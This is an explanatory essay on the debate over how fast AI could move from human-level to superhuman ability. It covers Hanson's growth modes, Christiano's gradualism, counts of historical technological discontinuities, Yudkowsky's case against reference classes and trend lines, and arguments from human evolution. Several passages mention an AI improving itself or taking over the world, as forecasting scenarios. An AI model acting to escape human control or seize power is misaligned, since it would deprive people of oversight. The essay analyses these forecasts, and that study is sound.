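# Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to forecasting AI takeoff from the history of technology

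## The case for forecasting AI takeoff from the history of technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that artificial intelligence could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. Forecasters call this transition takeoff. A takeoff is called fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years, though usage varies. The research group AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, used "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries. Many of the people who disagree with Yudkowsky argue that most past technologies improved gradually, so AI probably will too.

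That is an argument from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in past cases of a kind, used as a starting probability for a new case. The past cases are called the reference class. For someone who estimates how long a new kitchen will take from how long other people's kitchens took, those kitchens are the reference class. Yudkowsky would rather ask how the thing being forecast works. He cares about what *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by using its present ability to improve itself. He expresses this with the multiplication factor *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics, which is how much new improvement each unit of improvement brings about. The process grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

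The dispute began in 2008. That June, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published a forecast of the next great speed-up in economic growth, and late that year he and Yudkowsky argued about AI in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. Yudkowsky also published his technical report on reinvestment in 2013. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, restated the opposing case in his essay "Takeoff Speeds". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in September 2021, in one of the chat conversations that MIRI (2021) published late that year. Christiano is a gradualist, meaning he expects AI's abilities and effects to grow, perhaps very fast, but without a large jump near human level.

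### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson took the distinction between the inside view and the outside view from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster using the inside view thinks through the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events, while one using the outside view looks up how similar cases turned out. Hanson held that people rely much too heavily on the inside view because they forget how fast errors pile up when they reason about details. He thought nearly everything written about a coming "singularity" had this fault, so in *Outside View of Singularity* he tried to see how much he could forecast with the outside view alone.

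Hanson's reference class was the times when the rate of growth changed. He counted perhaps four: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. His IEEE Spectrum article of the same month, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the numbers. Over some 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, or one doubling every quarter of a million years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output under industry has doubled about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast as under farming. If another transition followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and Hanson concluded that the world economy would then double in between a week and a month.

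Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. Starting from six years instead gives about 37 days and 9 days, which matches the shorter figures. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, reported Hanson's estimate that the industrial transition is not finished and that the economy is slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

Hanson's projection rests on few cases. Only the transitions to farming and industry have usable growth rates from both before and after the change, and he called the earlier transitions very speculative. He thought it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but also pretty foolish to ignore them. In a later comment on *outside view as conversationhalter*, he complained that critics treated this one projection as his whole case.

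Hanson expected fast growth, with the economy doubling every month, but he denied that a single project would leave everyone else behind. He thought the first adopters of each new growth mode had gained a smaller lead than those of the mode before. When lineages cannot share information, a new insight spreads only as its holders displace everyone else, but when they can share it, their neighbours catch up. Britain started the industrial revolution and gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a good deal relative to outsiders. Hanson therefore expected moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

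Hanson also proposed a mechanism for this. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little. Most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use a technology. A system made of many such systems should improve more smoothly still, and the world economy most smoothly of all. Despite all the technical change between 1950 and 2003, Hanson found no single technology that had much effect on the growth of world output.

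Hanson argued against Yudkowsky using the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and to keep repeating the process. If any small group could outpace the rest of the world by improving itself, his seemed like a good candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a key insight. He argued that tools also need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate in a large community of builders and users, and that no team of that size can supply them.

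In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a world where *k* is slightly above 1. His 2013 paraphrase of Hanson's argument, which he noted Hanson had not confirmed, is roughly that clever agents have long been reinvesting their discoveries, and the result has been steady exponential growth. On this view, replacing carbon with silicon gives no reason to expect anything else. One AI among seven billion people would contribute a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, so growth would pick up gradually as AIs took over more of the work.

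### Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems

Christiano's argument, which does not rely on growth modes, starts from the observation that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. Somebody will therefore probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. Christiano then argues that this slightly worse system would itself transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Incredibly powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that merely very powerful AI had already radically changed. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through these steps one at a time. Yudkowsky grants that there will be precursors, and his main objection is that they need not have anything like the same effect.

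Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander quotes him as saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. The mediocre AI will already have sped up research, so the great one will add to a speedup that is already under way.

In a conversation with Ngo and colleagues that September, Christiano gave two reasons why he didn't expect anyone to skip a few steps by finding a trick that everyone else had missed. Making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he regards as a strong empirical fact about technology. More people work where the returns are larger, which he regards as a slightly weaker fact about sociology. A lone inventor in a neglected field may find a large improvement that takes little work (the Wright brothers are the disputed example),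 but in a crowded field, such as machine learning or semiconductors, many people have already looked. Christiano therefore expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew, and transformative AI to be "a giant industry rather than an innovation".

He also made a point about track records. Batteries, solar panels, robots and microscopes go on improving at about their usual pace, year after year. A forecaster who took trend breaks to be normal would be wrong nearly every time. Since Yudkowsky was presumably not surprised every year by solar panels, Christiano inferred that he must be making the same dull predictions as everyone else about ordinary technology, and that the real disagreement was over what sets AGI apart. (AGI is an artificial system with general intelligence, the ability to master many fields for which nobody specifically shaped it.)

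Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his pattern. His answer to the example of humans evolving from apes is separate, and depends on what natural selection was selecting for. According to Alexander, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano claims that the world economy will grow at close to 19% a year for some years before it grows 100% in a single year.

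A comment under *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of the criterion. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, AI output triples every year, and human output stays at 100. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, taking the total from 101 to 200. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would complete it, so takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 12.5. AI has then added only about an eighth to world output in the previous four years, so takeoff counts as fast.

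A "slow" takeoff in this sense can thus still be fast, and Hanson's own projection might be too fast to qualify. He wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, which leaves little room for a complete four-year doubling beforehand.

### How often past technologies have jumped

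So far the claim that technologies improve gradually has rested on examples. The largest attempt to count discontinuities is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three co-authors extended until 2020. They defined a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond what one would expect from the earlier trend, and measured it in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, a new device that reaches 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

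AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and its study covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years' progress, and fifteen had one of at least a century's. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump of at least a century's progress that was also robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. Ten events produced all of these robust jumps. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic telegraph among them.

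A third of trends is a high share for a gradualist to accept, but the researchers went looking for jumps, and they say their figure is at best a loose upper bound on how often an ordinary trend has one. Some of the trends also span thousands of years. In any given year, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large, robust jump.

The kind of measure mattered too:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
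|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument. Height and tonnage can jump when someone decides to pay for a monument, whereas many people are already working to improve measures closer to what buyers want. Nuclear weapons increased energy per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence was weak. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. However, the third row has only six trends, and the groups differ in how much history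 they cover.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the history of technology to AI. It calls the default chance of a large jump "quite low" and finds the arguments for treating AGI as a special case unconvincing, though it does not decisively reject them.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted to estimate how often technologies show discontinuities while avoiding the selection problem. For *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one quickly, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that nineteen seemed to have a discontinuity, thirteen might have had one and eighteen probably had none. He called twelve of the discontinuities "big", including those in printing, aluminium, radar and nuclear weapons. About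 24% of the sample therefore showed a plausible big discontinuity, but this relies on one person's judgement, and he warned that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many.

Sempere guessed that a third of his twelve would survive scrutiny as strict as AI Impacts', which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that their study had covered seven of the technologies he listed as plausibly big and confirmed a jump in three. At that rate, about five of the twelve would survive, or 10% of the sample. The two estimates roughly agree, and neither implies that big jumps are extremely rare.

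It isn't obvious that the history of printing presses and ships is evidence about minds, and Yudkowsky complains that each side picks the reference class that suits it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who took part in the 2021 conversations, defended the use of reference classes with an example. Someone who knows nothing about a woman named Alice should say that she probably doesn't keep a fake skeleton hidden in her home, and can only point to other people who don't. If they learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, they should change their answer a great deal, but until then other people are all they have to go on. Richard Ngo, another participant, added that old inventions are evidence about inventors as well as about physics, because they suggest how rare great leaps of insight are and how readily people overrate the difference between a new technology and the last one.

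Shah started from a probability of about 5% that AI would make a discontinuous jump in something people care about. He assumed for the sake of argument that one technology in twenty had made such a jump, and said he saw no particular detail about AI that should move him far from that figure. Sempere objected that his own sample pointed to a much higher rate.

Shah answered that 24% was pretty reasonable as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. The dispute over takeoff, however, concerns a jump around the time AI first reaches human level. AI research was about sixty years old by Shah's count, and a 24% chance spread evenly over sixty years is 0.4% a year, or 2% for any given five-year window. Sempere had raised his estimate of the chance that AI ever has a large, robust jump to 30%, with perhaps a 2% chance of it arriving in any given year if it does, which comes to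 3% for five years.

Shah had further reasons for a low estimate. He argued that many people have worked hard on AI for decades, so the easy discoveries have mostly been made. Nobody could point to anything that ought to cause a jump, whereas physicists could have foreseen the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The jump would also have to be enormous, which he compared to the first weapon able to destroy a city also destroying the Earth. Together, these reasons would have put his estimate well below 5% if he hadn't left room for the possibility that his whole way of thinking was wrong. He gave a higher probability to milder surprises, such as a one-year doubling of output with no four-year doubling before it.

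The 2% figure assumes that the chance of a jump is spread evenly over the years. Sempere warned that the yearly chance might differ between stages of a technology's life. If something about general intelligence makes a jump likely just when a system acquires it, most of the 24% belongs in that window, and the true figure could be even higher. Shah saw no reason why a jump would be more likely then. He would not treat "the first time bridges were longer than 10m" as special, and did not see why he should treat human-level intelligence differently.

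## Why Yudkowsky distrusts reference classes and trend lines

Yudkowsky agrees that the outside view often works. In the experiments he cites, people were far too optimistic about when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Picturing where, when and how they would shop made their guesses worse. They would have done better to ask when they had finished the year before.

Forecasting from a reference class suits Christmas shopping because this year's is very much like last year's. Yudkowsky expects the method to do worse when a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, especially when a forecaster applies a trend line from one kind of causal system to another. He thinks AI is such a case because it could use its abilities to improve itself. Farmers, scientists and chip designers all built on earlier inventions, but none of them could use those inventions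 to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

### Choosing a reference class

Yudkowsky thinks it's a warning sign that different people find different reference classes obvious. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Hanson used farming and industry. One online commenter put the "singularity" among beliefs in the coming of a new world, gave that class a success rate of 0%, and accused anyone who answered differently of taking the inside view. In Yudkowsky's experience, people with rival reference classes end up saying "I'm taking my reference class and going home," and he doesn't know what to do about such disagreements. When people hold rival causal models instead, he has some idea how to check the proposed causes against the evidence.

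He also finds their answers too exact. He doesn't think anyone can know that the economy's next growth mode will have a doubling time between a month and a year, as Hanson once forecast. He admits that this complaint is suspect, since he comes close to telling other people that they can't know something because he doesn't.

His 2013 report lists growth processes that behave quite differently. Exponentially more computing power raises a fixed chess program's rating only linearly. World output has grown roughly exponentially. The number of books written in Europe rose faster than exponentially after the invention of the printing press. Most of these processes kept to a fairly regular curve for reasons specific to each, so counting which curve is most common would not show which one AI will follow. Because all these facts are true at once, Yudkowsky wants a single causal model that fits them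 all.

A forecaster could answer the charge of false precision by using several reference classes and accepting a wide range of outcomes. They would still have to decide how much weight each class deserves, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some view of how AI works.

### The bookstore and the superbomb

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made the same objection in 2021 with two examples that Yudkowsky endorsed. In one, somebody walks into a bookstore and worries that it won't have the book they want, because most stores don't sell books. Since they already know they are in a bookstore, the base rate for stores in general is useless. Bensinger thought the base rate for technologies in general was just as useless to someone who already knows that they are "inventing a new human", because general intelligence, unlike telescopes, has taken over the world once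 before.

In the other example, an alien tells somebody in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let people build bombs that can destroy a city. The question is how likely the first such bomb is to also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. Bensinger answered that this depends on how the bomb works. The history of ship and building sizes is almost useless for estimating it, and even a little very uncertain physics would be more useful.

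Shah was willing to start at about 5% here too, the same figure he used for AI. As in his example of the woman who probably has no fake skeleton at home, he would then revise the number as he learned more, and he agreed that learning of "totally new physics" would be important. But he couldn't find anything comparable about AI. He didn't see why a human brain should be a different kind of thing from the neural networks that already recognise images. Bensinger replied that he wasn't appealing to mysterious physics, since humans are a known phenomenon. He said a closer comparison would be a bomb that uses processes like those in the Sun. By the end they nearly agreed. Shah accepted Bensinger's last statement of the argument and said that most of the disagreement was about whether AGI involves something like new physics. He guessed that it doesn't.

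So the bookstore example assumes the point in dispute. If AGI is a scaled-up version of present systems, we are still in the same store, and the record of ordinary technology applies.

Ngo found Bensinger's case against comparing different fields fairly compelling, though he allowed for deep similarities that nobody understands yet. He still thought we can learn something about inventors and forecasters from old inventions. Bensinger replied that even if great leaps of insight are rare, and an easy route to the bomb is therefore likelier than a hard one, we can't infer the explosive yield on either route from that. He seems right about yield, but it is less clear that this answers Ngo's point, because takeoff speed also depends on whether one group can get far ahead of the others, which depends on how rare great insights are.

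Carl Shulman, a researcher who mostly sided with Christiano, argued that bridges and AI might have something in common because thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, and the ideas found so far, including in computer science, have been small and numerous enough for the law of large numbers to work as a first approximation. He accepted that AI progress could accelerate wildly once AI was improving AI, but thought a massive algorithmic leap at exactly the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

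Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried instead that giving the kind of jump Yudkowsky describes more than a 5% chance, on the grounds that it depends on physical facts he doesn't know, would seem to commit him to the same odds for countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries. Their claims also depend on physical facts and sound plausible from the inside. He pointed to Peter Thiel, a phenomenally successful investor who has backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving them. Karnofsky already had good reasons to think that AI, unlike most inventions, might take over the world, but he had no comparable reason to expect a jump beyond the bare statement that general intelligence is different.

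This is a serious problem for anyone who discards base rates altogether. Inside-view stories are easy to invent, and a forecaster needs some way to reject most of them.

Yudkowsky thought that "AGIs are mostly like AGIs" and bear little resemblance to people or aircraft manufacturing. He did think natural selection, humans and AGI formed an obvious set, but one with too few members and too many differences among them for a legitimate outside view.

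He also accused gradualists of choosing their cases after seeing the results. He had heard that Steve Jobs looked for a successor at Apple and could not find anyone 90% as good, despite having almost unlimited money to offer. Billions of humans share nearly the same design, so gradualist reasoning should have predicted that Jobs had close rivals. If gradualists make an exception for Jobs only in hindsight, Yudkowsky said, their rule is like the claim that a coin always comes up heads on "Heady" occasions, which can't predict any toss in advance.

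Yudkowsky's example of chief executives was weak. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky could only cite his memory of a conversation. Shulman added that data on ability and income already imply that people who are extreme in several ways at once will be very rare. Christiano replied that he expects progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field, and that other technologies and AI benchmarks are much closer to future AI than chief executives are. His rule is reasonable, but it depends on judging which things are similar, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

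### The Lucas critique and Moore's law

Yudkowsky's argument against trend lines comes from economics. The Phillips curve describes a trade-off in which unemployment is low when inflation is high, and high when inflation is low. Economists had observed it while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate, and it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But when the Federal Reserve let inflation rise, employers and workers came to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. Milton Friedman, who had a model of the expectations behind the curve, had predicted that the trade-off would break down.

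In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a regularity observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people change their behaviour in response. To predict the effect of the change, an economist has to model what underlies the regularity, such as people's preferences and the technology and resources available to them. Economists call these microfoundations.

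A nuclear example in the 2013 report works the same way, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. Someone with only the graph would have expected the same after the next pull. Fermi understood the underlying physics and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. With a multiplication factor *k* of only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

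Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to Moore's law when he first met Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer would match a human brain, later a thousand brains and later still a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend produced by human engineers into a time when there would be minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at just the rate that the machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. (He adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.)

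On Yudkowsky's account, each generation of chips is harder to build than the last, and the historical trend shows how fast human engineers overcame that difficulty. Faster engineers should overcome it sooner. He illustrates this with a calculation that he calls fully as naive as Kurzweil's. Suppose researchers working at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the researchers then start running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of research take 9 months on the calendar, and the doubling after that takes 4.5. The total is

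18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months,

by which time computers would be infinitely fast.

The same idea works with continuous upgrades. Let *y* be the research time the researchers have experienced, and suppose computer speed grows as *e^y*. Because the researchers run at that speed, *dy/dt* = *e^y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*c* − *t*), so the speed is 1/(*c* − *t*), which goes to infinity at the finite time *c*. With an 18-month doubling time, that happens after about 26 months. The stepwise version takes longer because its researchers only upgrade once per doubling.

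Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure. Physical limits would stop the process, and he isn't confident that the curve would have even roughly this shape before then. Building chips also takes equipment and experiments, which don't speed up just because the researchers think faster. But he keeps the qualitative prediction that progress would be much faster than under the old trend. He asks us to imagine minds that run a million times as fast as ours, which he argues is physically possible because neurons are so slow. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds of our time, and as many years of thinking as separate Socrates from Turing in about 21 hours. He doubts that such minds would need 18 months to design their next chip.

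Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that anybody can count transistors but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge", and that other invented quantities might give different answers. Hanson's version of this objection was that new abstractions are far too easy to make up, so we should test them on familiar subjects before applying them to remote ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things."

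The premise that the engineers stayed the same is also flawed. Their brains did not change, but as one commenter pointed out, Moore's law has always depended on culture, machines and software as well, and all of these improved. Chip designers have long used faster chips to design the next ones. The trend therefore already includes some reinvestment, and the argument only applies to the kinds that humans could never make.

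Hanson modeled the future as an economy of software copies of human brains, in which more computers mean more workers. Yudkowsky argued that faster, larger or better-designed minds would be worth more than extra copies, because adding workers can't always speed up a task. He concluded that Hanson's growth forecasts would be far too low. Hanson replied that every model leaves out something important, so leaving something out doesn't mean he thinks it negligible.

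### What the vertical axis measures

A trend line also depends on what people choose to measure. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, but Yudkowsky was wary of benchmarks. He expected measured trends to hold up fairly well, partly because developers aim at whatever is being measured, but he expected the scores to drift away from the ability they are supposed to represent. He also complained that, in hindsight, someone can always choose a graph that shows a straight line.

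Their discussion of the board game Go shows how much the choice matters. Christiano first measured progress in "stones", the handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one, and put DeepMind's AlphaZero program about five years ahead of trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the unit in hindsight to make progress look predictable, and asked for Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. The suspicion was unfounded, because the graph Christiano used dated from 2014 and its stones were just a fixed number of Elo points. But when Christiano redid the calculation in Elo and corrected an omission, his estimate rose to about ten years.

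In Go, at least, it is clear what being better means. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI as a whole has no good scale. Temperature has one, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Benchmarks usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. For example, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on hard science questions, and that their successors outscored experts with doctorates. The improvement is clearly large, but the scores don't measure how large it is.

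Lewis compares two popular graphs of AI progress. An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rises in roughly a straight line, while the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, curves steeply upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If task length were proportional to ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it.

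This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of smooth graphs, but it is equally a problem for anyone who claims to see a jump, since changing the axis can create or remove one. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff avoids this problem because it uses world output, which has proper units.

Forecasters have also tried to date AGI by comparing computers with brains. Yudkowsky attacked this method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". It opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's character thinks it predictable that AGI will arrive eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution and because people will keep working on it. But he doesn't think the date is similarly predictable, since people foresaw nuclear weapons without foreseeing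 that they would arrive in 1945.

The essay's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power AGI would need and when that much would become affordable. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky objects that the computing power and effort required depend on what the builders know. He told Christiano that with a "Textbook From The Future" somebody could start from an empty file and build a self-improving AI in five person-years. Karnofsky defended Cotra's method as a way to bound the date, which it can do even if AGI arrives by a different route from the one it describes.

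Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluding that Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible and that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That favours Yudkowsky, who had expected AI sooner. But Alexander also finds that Cotra was right about how much could be gained from scaling, and that her contemporaries were mostly wrong when they challenged her assumptions.

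### The causal model Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky wanted to replace trend lines with a model of what different investments produce. In such a model, the strength of chess programs would depend on computing power and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms, rather than on the date, as it does in a trend line. He conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

A simple model of an AI that improves its own software needs only one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that software twice as efficient gets twice as much research done per month. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AIs now work 2^*r* times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. Progress therefore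 accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last and progress explodes. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last and progress slows down.

The 2013 report has some evidence about this number. Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but the power of its processors doubled in less time than the spending did, which puts *r* for chips above 1 in this simple model. Returns look much lower for science as a whole. Yudkowsky suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment has produced roughly constant progress each year, which he blames on social factors that dilute the average researcher's contribution. Neither result transfers straightforwardly to AI software. The modest returns chess programs get from extra computing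 power also suggest that better software may not yield proportionally more research.

Christiano used a model of this general kind. In a comment on the 2021 debate, he estimated that human researchers double the efficiency of AI about once a year, depending on investment. Once AI did most of the work, he expected a doubling every six months, followed by roughly hyperbolic growth, with each doubling faster than the last. So he accepts the main lesson of the Lucas critique, that a change in who does the research will change the trend. A gradualist can accept all this and still expect the trend to change gradually at first, as AI takes over more of the research.

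Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how fast AI will improve once it takes over its own improvement. Christiano argued that it will at first improve about as fast as humans had been improving it, because if it could go much faster, it would have taken over earlier. Yudkowsky thought this ignored how feedback loops behave, since a multiplication factor (*k*) of 0.999 produces a very different result from one of 1.001. Both can be right about their own models. A tiny change in *k* does decide whether a reaction dies out or grows, but just above 1 it may grow slowly, as it did in Fermi's pile.

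Christiano granted that in some models AI would go quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, and said he had wanted Yudkowsky to supply such a model. Yudkowsky had much the same complaint about "Takeoff Speeds", which he said never set out curves for the returns on investment in intelligence. He had at least tried to do so himself in 2013.

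## What Yudkowsky infers from human evolution

Yudkowsky's 2013 attempt to estimate the returns on intelligence relies mostly on one case, the evolution of humans from apes. Natural selection is slow, depends on random mutation and has no foresight. As far as he can tell, it worked in much the same way throughout the history of mammals, yet he sees no sign that each improvement to our ancestors' brains took longer than the one before. He argues that if steady pressure from such a poor design process kept producing smarter brains, minds that design themselves, and get better at it as they go, should improve much faster. Some steps of this argument are stronger than others.

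### Brain size

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in intelligence to better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information. He doesn't think quadrupling a chimpanzee's brain would produce a human. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if size were enough, our ancestors would probably have evolved human intelligence much sooner. The factor of four still counts against a claim he remembers hearing from people who dismissed superhuman AI, that each further step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Our ancestors evolved from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, to *Homo sapiens* without their brains growing a hundredfold.

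The growth of our ancestors' brains is further evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or to muscle. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should use the energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worth having. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting because people buy more light.

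Larger brains also make better algorithms more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. He thinks such a feedback loop may have driven part of human evolution. He also thinks an AI might take off merely because somebody ran it on far more computers, but he sees no good way to estimate how likely that is.

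He admits that brain sizes give little more than these qualitative lessons. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and some people today have unusually large heads without having killed their mothers at birth, so there has apparently been no strong recent pressure for bigger brains. Either additional brain tissue stopped adding much intelligence, or additional intelligence stopped adding children. (The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child.)

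Yudkowsky also says that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and any number of small changes. Neuron counts broadly support this comparison. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what they would expect of a primate brain enlarged to that size. Researchers still disagree about whether our prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large. The counts are slightly at odds with Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference lies in the algorithms, and size may have mattered more than he allowed, though similar counts don't show that the wiring is the same.

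### The pace of evolution

By Yudkowsky's dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

Yudkowsky argues that tools, campfires, throat anatomy and brain sizes all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating improvement. This is his answer to the objection that these are just three named fossils, and that nobody has measured how much smarter each was than the last. He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have had time to catch up. For example, chimpanzees should have reached strings of words while our ancestors were struggling to get from strings of words to full grammar. By comparison, millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over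 by having far better poison than the rest.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that selection for intelligence became much stronger. Once our ancestors competed mainly with their wits, 1.8 million years might have contained as much selection on brains as all of earlier animal history, and the short interval would then conceal a very difficult step. Yudkowsky's answer uses two standard results from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its bearer an advantage *s*, so that the bearer leaves on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other members of the population. It has about a 2*s* chance of spreading to everyone, and if it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, that gives

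chance of spreading = 2 × 0.03 = 6%

time to spread = 2 × 13.12 / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations.

At 20 years per generation, 875 generations is 17,500 years. If later mutations were only a hundredth as useful, with an advantage of 0.03%, their chance of spreading would fall to 0.06%. Each one that succeeded would need about 87,500 generations, or 1.75 million years, nearly all the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. Many mutations can spread at once, but evolution would still have slowed drastically. Yudkowsky therefore thinks stronger selection can't have hidden a collapse in returns. If there was more selection, it more likely means the gap between humans and chimpanzees is bigger than the short interval suggests.

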